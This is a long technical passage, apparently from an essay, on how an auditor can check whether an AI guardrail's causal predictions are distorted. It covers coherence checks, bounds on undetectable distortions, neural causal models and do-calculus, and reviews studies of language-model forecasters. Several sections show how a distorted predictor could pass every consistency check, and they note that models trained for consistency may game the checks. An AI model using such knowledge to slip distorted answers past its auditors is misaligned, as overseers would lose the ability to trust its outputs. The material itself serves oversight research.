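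If this system has no solution, a theorem of algebra called the Positivstellensatz guarantees an algebraic proof that it has none, and Ibeling and Icard show how to turn that proof into a contradiction derived from the axioms. If the system has a solution, they use it to build an SCM with a single background variable whose possible values are the complete descriptions.

A solution exists when the predictor takes all its answers from the rival SCM, but not when it changes only one answer. Four of the eight probabilities, the ones for treated patients, match those in the original SCM, and the other four are as follows.

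| Untreated patients: with the drug | Without the drug | Share of all patients, original SCM | Share of all patients, rival SCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| lives | lives | 0.0245 | 0.2043 |
| lives | dies | 0.0105 | 0.4347 |
| dies | lives | 0.2025 | 0.0227 |
| dies | dies | 0.4725 | 0.0483 |

Both columns add up to 0.71. In both, 0.227 of all patients go without the drug and live, and 0.483 go without it and die. The second column does not lead to any contradiction.

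A coherence check can show at most that no SCM fits the answers. If the auditor adds data checks, the two together can show at most that no SCM fits both the answers and the files. They can therefore catch any false answer to an identified query. For other queries, they can't rule out an answer that at least one fitting SCM gives.

Real audits will fall short of even this limit. Ibeling and Icard prove that a computer can check whether a set of statements is coherent using memory that grows only polynomially with their length. They don't give a similar guarantee for running time, and the known methods for problems of this kind can take exponentially long. An auditor with thousands of answers would probably have to test only a sample of the possible contradictions.

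Failing a coherence check also doesn't prove that a predictor is distorted. One of the axioms rules out causal loops, so if insomnia causes anxiety in some people, anxiety can't cause insomnia in anyone. If an honest predictor is uncertain which of these causes the other and averages over both possibilities, it will give each a positive probability, and its answers will break the axiom. A fair auditor would therefore have to accept answers that come from a mixture of SCMs, which weakens the check further.

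### Checks on language-model forecasters

Researchers have tried coherence checks on real AI systems, partly because the checks work before anyone knows the right answers. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed them for systems that might outperform the people evaluating them. They found that a chess engine gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions, and that GPT-4's forecasts of sports records moved back and forth over time. An AI judge granted bail to one defendant only after the researchers added a felony to his or her criminal record. They say the checks can reveal mistakes but don't establish that a system's other decisions are correct.

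In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether a forecaster's coherence is related to its accuracy. They collected 242 questions from forecasting websites and used another 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles, all with known outcomes. From these they generated sets of logically related questions for ten checks. One check is whether the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1. Another is whether the probability of P, multiplied by the probability of Q given P, equals the probability of both. They built forecasters on eight language models and gave most of these forecasters 5,000 sets of questions each, asking every question separately.

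To score incoherence, they treated the forecasts as betting prices and calculated the profit a trader could guarantee whatever happened. A forecaster failed a check if its answers were at least as incoherent as giving an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6. By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini failed the negation check on 58% of the sets from forecasting websites. Some tolerance is necessary because language models give slightly different answers each time, but it also lets small distortions pass. If an auditor of the drug predictor ignored gaps of up to ten percentage points, the predictor could raise its answer for do(X=1) from 0.25 to 0.30 without changing anything else.

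Accuracy could also be measured with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if not), so lower scores are better. Across forecasters, the correlation between overall incoherence and the Brier score was 0.62 for the website questions and 0.49 for the news questions. Correlations for single checks varied widely. They were 0.92 and 0.71 for the check on conditional probabilities, and 0.60 and −0.36 for the negation check. Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few forecasters, and that the correlation comes partly from better models being both more coherent and more accurate.

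A later experiment found a stronger correlation. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) gave 15 models the past 60 days of returns for a stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range or combination of ranges. They used four ranges, which gave 14 such events, and asked about each in a separate session. One model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 to the two combined. A trader could buy bets on the two separate ranges, sell a bet on the combined range, and make money whatever the stock did, which is known as a Dutch book.

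The guaranteed profit per unit staked varied about a hundredfold between models, from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the models ranked similarly on both measures, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This test also covers every possible contradiction among the 14 events, because Bruno de Finetti proved that a trader can guarantee a profit if and only if no probability distribution fits all the stated probabilities. His theorem is the counterpart of the completeness result for a single layer, and it has the same limitation, which is that coherent answers can still be false. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who was certain that every stock would rise by exactly 150% would be coherent.

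When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B in one prompt, its incoherence nearly disappeared. This may partly explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on two simpler checks, both of which compare the probabilities of different outcomes of the same event. An auditor should therefore ask related questions in separate sessions, so that a predictor can't adjust its answers to fit one another. This precaution would help against a careless distortion but not against a predictor that takes every answer from the same rival SCM.

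### Why the correlation may not extend to causal questions

Even if more coherent forecasters tend to be more accurate, coherence can improve without much gain in accuracy. This is one problem for an auditor who takes coherence as a sign that a predictor's causal answers are accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusts its answers to remove contradictions. It became more coherent on the checks used for the adjustments, but it did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. They also note that a forecaster could pass several of the checks by answering 50% to everything, and warn that a model trained to be consistent might learn to satisfy the checks without forecasting any better.

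Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success. They trained a small language model to revise sets of related forecasts by GPT-5.1, using the reasoning behind each one. On 1,587 test questions, this lowered the Brier score by 9.3% and reduced three measures of inconsistency by 82–90%. Two of the methods they compared it with removed all violations of their constraints but produced less accurate forecasts. One moved the forecasts to the nearest consistent values, which lowered the Brier score by only 2.8%. The other used a language model without special training to revise the forecasts, which raised the score by 4.0%, making them less accurate than the inconsistent originals.

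Applying the first of these methods to the predictor that changed only one answer shows what goes wrong. Its answers were 0.854 for survival if everyone takes the drug, 0.022 for the untreated dead and 0.108 for the untreated survivors. The nearest values that satisfy the equation linking the layers are 0.384, 0.249 and 0.215. The first answer is now much closer to the truth, and the total squared error is smaller. But all three answers are now wrong instead of one, and the contradiction that would have alerted the auditor is gone.

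Another problem is that the correlation may come from learning from known outcomes, which could improve coherence and accuracy together. Researchers can measure accuracy only on questions whose outcomes they eventually learn. Andrews's *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes an experiment in which training on the outcomes of forecasts also made them more coherent, even though the training didn't target coherence. For an unidentified causal question, the records contain no outcome to learn from. Training could therefore make a model coherent and very good at forecasting recorded events without bringing it any closer to the right value of q.

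The checks in these forecasting experiments also test only the observational layer. When Paleka and colleagues ask for the probability of Q given P, they mean the probability of Q if P turns out to be true, not if somebody makes it true. In the drug example, such a check would compare the survival rate among the treated, 0.741, with the share of patients who take the drug and the share who take it and live. The rival SCM gets all three values right, so it would pass.

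Two drug predictors, one using the true SCM and the other the rival, would sit at the same point on a chart of coherence against accuracy. Both are perfectly coherent, and they have the same expected Brier score on every question that can be answered from the files. But one predicts a survival probability of 0.25 under do(X=1), and the other predicts 0.854. To find out which is right without further assumptions, somebody would have to give the drug to patients whom the doctors would have left untreated.

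## How large can an undetected distortion be?

The predictor that used the rival SCM put survival under do(X=1) at 0.854, when the true value is 0.25. Any value from 0.215 to 0.925 would also have passed every consistency check. These limits come from a short calculation that works for any action and any outcome.

### The range that the records allow

Suppose we want to know how common an outcome y would be if everyone underwent an action x. A share P(x) of cases undergo the action anyway, so forcing it on everyone changes nothing for them. The cases that have both the action and the outcome, a share P(x, y) of the total, would still have the outcome. In the other cases, a share 1 − P(x), nobody took the action, and any fraction of them from none to all might have the outcome if somebody did. Therefore

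P(x, y) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ P(x, y) + 1 − P(x).

The width of this range is 1 − P(x), the share of cases without the action. In the drug example, the unknown fraction is q, the share of untreated patients who would survive if they took the drug. P(x, y) is 0.215 and 1 − P(x) is 0.71, so the range runs from 0.215 to 0.925. The epidemiologist James Robins published bounds on treatment effects in 1989, and the economist Charles Manski did so in 1990 (Balke and Pearl, *Counterfactual Probabilities*, 2013; first published in 1994).

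For every value in the range, some SCM fits the files and gives that value, so consistency checks can't rule any of them out. The largest undetectable distortion is therefore the distance from the honest answer to the farther end of the range. An honest predictor that knew the true equations would answer 0.25, so an undetectable distortion could be as large as 67.5 percentage points upwards but only 3.5 downwards. If the predictor had only the files, its honest answer would depend on its starting beliefs. Whatever that answer is, the largest undetectable distortion is at least half the width of the range.

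More records of the same kind would not narrow the range. A million files instead of 10,000 would cut the sampling error in the 0.215 figure from about 0.4 percentage points to 0.04, but the range would still be 71 points wide.

Splitting the patients by hypertension doesn't narrow the overall range either, but it does show that survival under do(X=1) is much less certain for patients without hypertension. Doctors treat 90% of patients with hypertension, and all of those treated live, so survival in this group under do(X=1) must be between 0.90 and 1. They treat only 10% of patients without hypertension, whose survival under do(X=1) could be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.902. A predictor can therefore be wrong by up to 10 percentage points about the first group and up to 90 about the second.

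The simpler bounds above depend on the rule that patients who take the drug anyway have the same outcome when everyone takes it. People often call these bounds assumption-free, as Balke and Pearl call their own bounds for clinical trials. Wang and colleagues explain that the rule holds only if there is one version of the treatment. They add a second condition, that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. Vaccines can violate this condition, because a person's risk of infection also depends on who else has had the vaccine. If the official's order caused a shortage and hospitals gave weaker doses as a result, survival could fall below 0.215.

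### Why the records can't show whether the drug helps

The same formula gives a range for survival if no one takes the drug. The untreated survivors make up 0.227 of all patients and the treated make up 0.29, so the range is 0.227 to 0.517. The effect of the drug is the difference between the two survival rates.

| Quantity | Lowest value that fits the files | Highest value that fits the files | True value |
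|---|---|---|---|
| Survival if everyone is treated | 0.215 | 0.925 | 0.25 |
| Survival if no one is treated | 0.227 | 0.517 | 0.40 |
| Effect of the drug | −0.302 | +0.698 | −0.15 |

The effect is highest when survival under do(X=1) is at the top of its range and survival under do(X=0) is at the bottom. A single SCM can produce both, because the first range comes from uncertainty about the untreated patients and the second from uncertainty about the treated ones. The files are consistent with an SCM in which every untreated patient would live with the drug and every treated patient would die without it. The opposite SCM gives the lowest effect.

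We can also read the limits on the effect from the records. At best, the drug saved everyone who took it and lived, and would have saved everyone who went without it and died. These groups make up 0.215 + 0.483 = 0.698 of all patients. At worst, it killed everyone who took it and died, and would have killed everyone who went without it and lived. These groups make up 0.075 + 0.227 = 0.302 of all patients. The two totals add to 1 because each patient belongs to exactly one of the four groups.

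With two treatment options, the range of possible average effects therefore has a width of 1, whatever the data. Without the records, the effect could be anything from −1 to +1, so the records halve the range. The remaining range always includes zero, so records alone can never prove that a treatment has any average effect.

A guardrail would calculate that treating everyone divides the odds of death by 42 if it used answers from the most favourable SCM, or multiplies them by 3.9 if it used answers from the least favourable one. The drug actually doubles the odds, and the hospital's files are consistent with all three effects.

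### Actions that people rarely or never take

The width is 1 − P(x), so an undetected distortion can be larger when the action is rarer in the records. The last column of the table below assumes that the outcome occurred in half of the cases where the action was taken.

| Share of cases with the action, P(x) | Width of the range | Range for P(y \| do(x)) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.495 to 0.505 |
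| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.005 to 0.995 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |

The width depends on the share of cases in which the action was taken, not their number. Ten thousand recorded instances of an action still leave a width of 0.99 if they come from a million cases. People may have chosen to act in those instances because they expected the action to go well there.

A guardrail will often judge actions near the bottom of this table. When an AI agent has just written a software patch, nobody has deployed it, so P(x) is 0. Plans with many steps are also likely to be new, even if each step is familiar. If a plan involves ten independent yes-or-no choices, and people choose yes half the time on each, the exact combination occurs in about one record in a thousand, and the width is 0.999.

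If an action has never been taken, every record comes from a case of abstaining, so the records determine the probability of harm from abstaining. An undetected distortion can therefore only be in the predictor's answer about acting, which could put the probability of harm anywhere from 0 to 1 without conflicting with any record.

Engineers have deployed thousands of similar patches and can sensibly judge a routine patch by how those turned out. But this assumes that the new patch resembles the old ones in whatever determines the damage. The old ones may have been unusually safe, because engineers tend to deploy patches that have passed review. The assumption also becomes less plausible as the proposed action becomes more unusual.

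### Narrowing the range with a partial assumption

An auditor who is willing to assume something about how the data came about can often narrow the range, though not to a single answer. A well-studied case is a clinical trial in which a lottery assigns the treatment but some participants don't follow their assignment. Those who skip the drug may, for example, be sicker than those who take it, so comparing the two groups can mislead as much as it did in the hospital's files.

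Balke and Pearl make two assumptions about such trials:

- The assignment is independent of all the unobserved factors that affect the participants. The lottery ensures this.
- The assignment affects the outcome only through the treatment that participants actually take. Giving the other group a placebo helps to ensure this.

A variable that meets both conditions is called an *instrumental variable*, or instrument. The assumptions are only partial, because unobserved factors may still influence both who takes the drug and who benefits from it.

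In *Bounds on Treatment Effects from Studies with Imperfect Compliance* (1997), Balke and Pearl applied this approach to a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug. They sorted participants by whether they took enough of the drug and whether their cholesterol fell by at least 28 points, which they counted as an improvement.

| | Share of the group assigned the drug | Share of the group assigned the placebo |
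|---|---|---|
| Took the drug and improved | 0.473 | 0 |
| Took the drug and did not improve | 0.139 | 0 |
| Did not take the drug and improved | 0.073 | 0.081 |
| Did not take the drug and did not improve | 0.315 | 0.919 |

Because the groups come from a lottery, each is representative of all the participants. Nobody in the placebo group took the drug, so the share of people who would improve without it is 0.081. In the other group, the share who took the drug and improved is 0.473, and the share who didn't take it is 0.388. By the formula above, the share who would improve if everyone took it is between 0.473 and 0.861. The effect of the drug is therefore between 0.392 and 0.780.

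So the drug raises the chance of improvement by at least 39 percentage points, even though more than a third of the people assigned to it didn't take it properly. If the two groups were the same size and the auditor didn't know which group each person was in, the records would be consistent with any effect from about −0.15 to 0.85. Knowing the assignment, together with the two assumptions, reduces the width of this range from 1 to 0.388 and shows that the effect is positive.

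The range can't be wider than the sum of the groups' noncompliance rates, and it is sometimes narrower. Balke and Pearl point out that Robins's and Manski's bounds for such trials are not the tightest possible, although in the cholestyramine trial the simple calculation already gives the tightest range.

A false assumption can also narrow the range so much that it excludes the truth. Suppose the auditor of the drug predictor treats hypertension as an instrument, because doctors prescribe the drug for it. If this were correct, patients with and without hypertension would have the same survival rate under do(X=1). That rate would have to be between 0.90 and 1 to fit the data on patients with hypertension, and between 0.002 and 0.902 to fit the data on those without it. The auditor would conclude that it is between 0.900 and 0.902, when the true value is 0.25.

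The assumption is false because natural resistance causes hypertension and also helps patients survive. But the auditor couldn't discover this from the files, since the ranges for the two groups overlap. In this audit, a predictor that output 0.25 would fail and one that output 0.901 would pass.

### Computing the range with a linear programme

Balke and Pearl's general method for finding such ranges sorts cases by how each variable would respond to its causes. However complicated the unobserved factors are, a patient's survival can respond to a yes-or-no treatment in only four ways, which correspond to the four kinds of patient in the drug example.

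The unknowns are the shares of cases with each combination of responses, and for treatment and survival alone there are eight. The calculation then has three steps:

1. For each kind of record, write an equation stating that the shares of the combinations that produce it add up to its recorded frequency.
2. Write the query as a sum of shares. For survival under do(X=1), add up all the combinations in which the patient lives with the drug.
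3. Find the smallest and largest values of that sum that satisfy the equations, with no share below zero.

The third step is a linear programme, a standard type of problem for which reliable software exists. We can add extra knowledge as further constraints. For example, if laboratory work showed that at most a tenth of the untreated patients would survive if given the drug, the upper limit on survival under do(X=1) would fall from 0.925 to 0.286, and the predictor that gives 0.854 would fail the audit.

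For small problems, Balke and Pearl also show how to derive formulas for the bounds, so the optimisation doesn't have to be rerun for each new dataset. MRC IEU's R package *bpbounds* implements their bounds for yes-or-no treatments and outcomes and instruments with two or three categories. It also covers cases where one study measured the treatment and another measured the outcome, if both recorded the instrument.

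One of the method's two main difficulties is the number of possible responses. A yes-or-no variable with k yes-or-no causes can respond to them in 2^(2^k) ways, which is 16 for two causes, 256 for three and more than four billion for five. Adding hypertension to the drug example, as a possible cause of both treatment and survival, raises the number of unknown shares from 8 to 128.

The other difficulty is that some problems aren't linear. Balke and Pearl warn that the optimisation may then stop at a local optimum, a value that no small change can improve although a better one exists elsewhere. The resulting bounds would be false because the computed range would be too narrow, and an auditor who relied on them would underestimate how large the distortion could be. Researchers can sometimes convert such problems into linear ones. *A unified framework for bounding causal effects on the always-survivor*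 (2024) does this for studies in which the way people enter the study makes the query a ratio.

### Searching for the range with neural networks

*The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) develops a method that doesn't require listing every possible response. Its co-authors include Bareinboim, who also worked on the theorem, and Yoshua Bengio, who also worked on the Scientist AI proposal. The method uses a *neural causal model*, an SCM in which each equation is a neural network and the background variables are random numbers between 0 and 1. The paper proves that for any SCM there is a neural causal model that gives the same answers at all three layers, and shows that the causal hierarchy theorem still applies to these models.

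They illustrate this with an invented study of diet and blood pressure, in which 56% of people eat plenty of vegetables. They construct four neural causal models that match the observational data exactly. If everyone ate this diet, the share with high blood pressure would be 0.211, 0.375, 0.516 or 0.648, depending on the model, compared with 0.469 in the true SCM. A researcher might therefore conclude that the diet lowers blood pressure, raises it or has no effect. The lowest and highest shares differ by 0.4375, exactly the share of people who don't eat the diet.

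To find the range for a query, the method trains two copies of the model on the same data. Both learn to give the recorded data a high probability, but the training also rewards one copy for a high answer to the query and the other for a low one. The weight on this second goal shrinks during training, so that fitting the data matters most by the end. The query is probably identified if the two copies finish with nearly the same answer, and probably not if their answers are far apart. In that case, the gap between the answers is an estimate of how large an undetected distortion can be.

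Unlike the simple formula, this method needs a causal diagram, which specifies the inputs to each network and which networks share random numbers. Xia and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the method correctly determines which queries are identified.

They tested the method on eight small diagrams, four in which the effect of a treatment is identified and four in which it isn't. For each diagram they generated 20 datasets of 10,000 records and trained pairs of models for 3,000 passes through the data. In the unidentified cases, the gap between the two models opened quickly and stayed wide. The method correctly recognised every dataset from two of the unidentified diagrams. One was a treatment and an outcome with an unobserved common cause, as in the drug example without hypertension, and the other was a trial with an instrument. In the identified cases,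 the gap closed slowly, so accuracy improved only gradually during training.

The tests support using the method to detect open queries, but they are weaker evidence that it measures the range accurately. Xia and colleagues scored whether the method classified each query correctly, which it can do without the two models reaching the true ends of the range. They also acknowledge that perfect optimisation is rare in practice, and that nobody fully understands how errors in fitting the data affect the answers about interventions.

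For an auditor, a wide gap is therefore stronger evidence than a narrow one. Two models that fit the data well but disagree by 60 points show that a distortion of about that size could go unnoticed. If they disagree by only 5 points, the true range might be narrow, or training might have failed to find its highest and lowest values.

Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, list three obstacles to using neural causal models on complex real problems. Optimisation is difficult with many variables, the raw data may be images or text, and people often can't specify the full causal diagram. They therefore group detailed variables into coarser ones and train the model on those. In one of their examples, a study of diet and body weight replaces the amounts of carbohydrate, fat and protein in a meal with its total calories.

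This makes the problem smaller, and people have to specify fewer causal assumptions. Their experiments include image data. But a model that records only calories can't distinguish two meals with the same calories but different ingredients, so someone has to judge whether the difference matters. An auditor checking a guardrail's answer about a software patch would face all three obstacles, and would also have to decide which features of the patch and the surrounding system to include in the model.

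## Which assumptions let an auditor check a causal answer?

A causal diagram can sometimes narrow the range of possible answers to a single value. In the drug example, with one assumption about how doctors choose their patients, an auditor who has only the hospital's files can show that 0.854 is wrong and 0.25 is right. But the auditor can't tell from the files whether that assumption is true.

### Adjusting for hypertension

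In a causal diagram, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first may directly affect the second, and a two-headed arrow means that the two may share unobserved causes. The diagram leaves out the equations and the background probabilities. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that the knowledge in a diagram lies in its missing arrows, since an arrow allows a direct effect of any size, including zero, while a missing arrow rules one out.

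Suppose the auditor of the drug predictor draws arrows from hypertension to both treatment and survival, and from treatment to survival. They also draw a two-headed arrow between hypertension and survival, because something like natural resistance might affect both. Drawing no two-headed arrow to treatment assumes that, apart from hypertension, doctors respond only to things that have no bearing on survival. This happens to be true in the invented world.

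Among patients with the same hypertension status, treatment is then as good as random. Wang and colleagues call this condition conditional ignorability and write it as A ⊥ Y(a) | L, which means that once we know the recorded characteristics L, the treatment A that a patient gets is independent of how the patient would fare under treatment a. The treated patients in each group can therefore stand in for the whole group. All the treated patients with hypertension lived, and so did 1.64% of those without it. Hypertension occurs in 23.75% of patients, so

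P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.0164 = 0.25.

The same calculation for withholding the drug gives 0.2375 × 0.7 + 0.7625 × 0.3066 = 0.40. Both answers are exactly right. This method is called *adjustment*, and its general formula is

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z).

Survival among the treated, 0.741, is an average of the same two survival rates used in the adjusted estimate, but with different weights. It is weighted by the share of treated patients who have hypertension, about 74%, while the adjusted estimate is weighted by the share of all patients who do, 24%.

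With 10,000 files, the standard error of the adjusted result is about half a percentage point. The predictor that gives 0.854 is off by 60 points, so the auditor catches it.

Adjustment works only if some patients in every group took the drug. If doctors had never given it to patients without hypertension, there would be no survival rate under treatment for that group, which makes up 76% of patients. A diagram can't supply missing records, so adjustment can't estimate the effect of an action that nobody has ever taken, such as deploying a new software patch.

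### Why the files can't support the assumption

The auditor's diagram connects every pair of variables, so it fits any set of files. We can always choose how common hypertension is, how often doctors treat each group, and how often each kind of patient survives so that an SCM with this diagram reproduces the records exactly. Pearl (2013), in *On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables* (first published in 1995), notes that statistical data can never refute a model whose diagram is complete in this way.

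So the data that exposed the distortion can't test the assumption that made it detectable. Someone could defend the answer of 0.854 by proposing a diagram with one more two-headed arrow, between treatment and survival. In the rival SCM behind that answer, treatment and survival do share a hidden cause, U_x, which helps decide who gets the drug and also affects how patients would respond if someone overruled their doctors. Both the original SCM and the rival fit the larger diagram and the files.

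Hidden causes aren't the only source of such disputes. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example with no hidden common causes, in which the files leave the direction of the arrows open. There are three yes-or-no variables, which we could read as exercise (X), good sleep (Z) and good mood (Y). In one SCM, exercise is a fair coin flip, sleep copies exercise with a 10% chance of error, and mood copies sleep with a 10% chance of error. In the other SCM, mood is the coin flip, sleep copies mood, and exercise copies sleep, with the same error rates. (The chapter lets the two error rates differ.)

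| | Exercise → sleep → mood | Mood → sleep → exercise |
|---|---|---|
| All three variables equal | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Only mood differs from the other two | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Only exercise differs from the other two | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Only sleep differs from the other two | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Good mood among people who exercise | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Good mood if everyone exercises | 0.82 | 0.50 |

The two SCMs give every possible record the same probability. In both, exercise and mood are independent among people who sleep equally well. Yet making everyone exercise would raise the share of people in a good mood from 50% to 82% in the first SCM and leave it unchanged in the second. An auditor who knew that the exercise came before the mood could rule out the second SCM, but couldn't learn that order from the probabilities.

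### The rules of do-calculus

Adjustment is one of several ways to turn a question about an action into a question about records. In 1995, Pearl proposed a general set of rules for doing this, called *do-calculus*. In plain words, the rules are:

1. **Ignoring an observation.** We can drop an observation from a query if it carries no information about the outcome, given the actions taken and everything else we know.
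2. **Exchanging an action for an observation.** We can treat setting a variable as if we had merely seen it take that value, provided the variable and the outcome are connected only through the variable's own effects.
3. **Ignoring an action.** We can drop an action from a query if it makes no difference to the outcome, given everything else in the query.

Whether a rule applies depends only on the diagram. To check rule 2, for example, we delete the arrows that leave the variable in question and see whether anything still connects it to the outcome. If we also set other variables in the query from outside, we delete the arrows that enter them, because their usual causes no longer affect them.

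A path in the diagram can connect two variables without a direct arrow between them. If one variable affects another through a third, or if a third affects both, knowing the third variable's value blocks the path. If both variables affect a third, knowing its value opens the path. Two dice are independent, for instance, but once we know their sum, we can work out either one from the other. So adjusting for more variables can make an answer worse. If hypertension shared one hidden cause with treatment and another with survival, adjusting for hypertension would create a misleading association between treatment and survival.

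With these rules, we can derive the adjustment formula for the drug in three steps:

1. Split survival under the order into survival with and without hypertension, weighted by how common hypertension would be under the order. This is ordinary probability.
2. Replace that weight with how common hypertension is in the files. Rule 3 allows this because the drug doesn't affect hypertension.
3. Replace survival under the order, within each group, with survival among the treated in that group. Rule 2 allows this because, given hypertension, only the drug's own effects connect treatment with survival.

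The rules can also identify an effect when the treatment and the outcome do share a hidden cause. Suppose the drug could affect survival only by changing the level of some protein, which the files record. Suppose also that no hidden factor affects the protein together with either treatment or survival. The auditor can then read the drug's effect on the protein directly from the files and find the protein's effect on survival by adjusting for treatment. Combining the two gives

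P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(y | z, x′) P(x′),

where z is the protein level and x′ runs over both treatment options. This is called the front-door formula. Bareinboim and colleagues also describe a four-variable diagram to which neither formula applies directly. Pearl recalled that he could not find a solution by any of his usual methods until Bareinboim suggested trying do-calculus.

### Listing the answers that an auditor can check

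Do-calculus is *complete*, which means that if a query about interventions is identified from the diagram and the observational data, some sequence of the rules leads to a formula. So if an auditor tries the rules and fails to find a formula, either the query isn't identified or the auditor missed a step. Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions*, and Huang and Valtorta (2012), in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*, proved completeness independently (both papers first appeared in 2006). Huang and Valtorta also show that rule 1 is unnecessary, because rules 2 and 3 can always replace it.

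The proofs provide algorithms, so nobody has to search for the right sequence by hand. Shpitser and Pearl's algorithm takes a diagram and a query and returns either a formula or a part of the diagram that makes the query unidentifiable. They use that part to construct two SCMs that fit the diagram and give the same observational probabilities but different answers to the query. The drug example's original SCM and the rival that gives 0.854 are such a pair for the diagram in which treatment and survival may share a hidden cause.

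An auditor can therefore list the checkable answers before asking the predictor anything. The table below does this for three diagrams of the drug example. The middle diagram is the auditor's. The left one has no direct arrow from hypertension to survival, and the right one adds a hidden common cause of treatment and survival. "Open" means the files and the diagram together don't determine the answer.

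| Query | No direct effect of hypertension on survival | The auditor's diagram | Hidden common cause of treatment and survival added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival if everyone is treated | 0.25 | 0.25 | open |
| Survival if no one is treated | 0.40 | 0.40 | open |
| Survival if someone induces hypertension in everyone | 0.265 | open | open |
| Treated patients who would have lived without the drug | 0.597 | 0.597 | open |
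| Untreated dead whom the drug would have saved | open | open | open |

The last two queries are counterfactual, so do-calculus doesn't cover them. The 0.597 comes from conditional ignorability, which lets untreated patients with the same hypertension status stand in for the treated ones. The assumptions don't determine an exact answer to the final query, because it depends on how the same patient would fare both with and without the drug. But under either of the first two diagrams, the answer must lie between 0.015 and 0.038, so the auditor would reject the rival SCM's answer of 0.90.

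An auditor who assumes more can check more causal answers. If no two variables in a diagram share a hidden cause, every query about interventions is identified, provided the records cover every combination of values. Bareinboim and colleagues consider this assumption too strict for most real settings. Wang and colleagues point out that conditional ignorability usually concerns only one effect, whereas ruling out all hidden common causes concerns the whole system. Conditional ignorability is therefore easier to defend for an auditor with a single question.

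Completeness also assumes that nothing is known about the form of the equations. For example, an instrument, such as the lottery in the cholestyramine trial, does not generally identify the effect of a treatment. But Pearl notes that if the equations are linear and the variables are on a standard scale, the effect is the instrument's correlation with the outcome divided by its correlation with the treatment. "Open" in the table therefore means open without such assumptions.

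### Assumptions that the files can refute

A diagram with missing arrows can conflict with the data. In the simplest conflicts, the diagram implies that two variables are unrelated among cases with the same value of a third, which is called *conditional independence*, but they are related in the data.

Suppose someone defends the naive answer of 0.741 for survival under do(X=1) with a diagram in which hypertension affects treatment, treatment affects survival, and there are no other arrows. If the diagram were correct, survival would not depend on hypertension among patients with the same treatment. But in the files, 100% of the treated patients with hypertension lived, compared with 1.6% of those without it. The auditor can therefore reject the diagram and the argument for 0.741 that relies on it.

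If a diagram has no hidden variables, conditional independences are its only testable consequences. Hidden variables can add others, such as the *Verma constraint*, which Thomas Verma described with Pearl. Suppose a lottery assigns people to one of two diets, which affect their blood pressure. Doctors then prescribe a drug based on blood pressure alone, and blood pressure and survival share a hidden cause. We want to test the claim that neither diet nor blood pressure affects survival except through the drug.

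This claim does not make diet and survival independent within any group in the files. But it does imply that a certain weighted average is the same for both diets. For people on each diet who took the drug, we work out the survival rate at each level of blood pressure, then average these rates according to how common each level is among everyone on that diet. In symbols,

Σ_b P(d | a, b, c) P(b | a) does not depend on a,

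where a is the diet, b the blood pressure, c the prescription and d survival. Suppose that, among people who took the drug, 80% of those with high blood pressure and 40% of those with low blood pressure survive, whichever diet they are on. If half of the people on one diet and a quarter of those on the other have high blood pressure, the averages are 0.6 and 0.5. They differ, so the claim is false.

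Other constraints are inequalities, such as Pearl's *instrumental inequality*, which tests whether a variable can be an instrument. In the cholestyramine trial, 8.1% of the placebo group improved, and none of them took the drug. The lottery makes the two groups comparable, so at most 8.1% of the group assigned the drug could have gone without it and improved. The actual figure was 7.3%, which passes the test. A figure of 12% would have been evidence that the assignment itself affected people's health or that the lottery had gone wrong.

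The test is less helpful with hypertension, which the previous section showed to be a false instrument. If it were a real one, the patients with and without hypertension would respond to the drug in the same way. Among those with hypertension, 90% took the drug and lived, so at least 90% of all patients would live with it. Among those without hypertension, 9.8% took the drug and died, so at least 9.8% of all patients would die with it. Together,

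P(X=1, Y=1 | Z=1) + P(X=1, Y=0 | Z=0) = 0.900 + 0.098 = 0.998,

which is just below the limit of 1. The false instrument passes. If doctors had treated 20% of the patients without hypertension instead of 10%, the second term would have been 0.197 and the sum 1.097. That would mean that at least 90% of patients would live with the drug and at least 19.7% would die with it, which is impossible, so the auditor could have rejected the instrument from the files alone.

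Pearl says that the test can screen out very bad instruments but is not guaranteed to detect every violation. According to *Graphical methods for inequality constraints in marginalized DAGs* (2012), the inequality is exact when all three variables have two values, which means that any data that pass could have come from some SCM with a valid instrument. So no other analysis of the same three columns could show that hypertension is a false instrument. With three-valued instruments there are further constraints, and if the treatment is a continuous dose, there are none.

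Ideally, an auditor would have a complete list of a diagram's testable consequences. *On the Testable Implications of Causal Models with Hidden Variables* (2013) gives a systematic procedure for finding Verma-type constraints, but leaves open whether it finds them all. Sachs, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Complete Constraints in Hidden Variable Models*, go further for variables with finitely many values. Their method starts from the response types that Balke and Pearl used to compute bounds, then eliminates the unobservable shares of each type, leaving only equations and inequalities between recorded frequencies.

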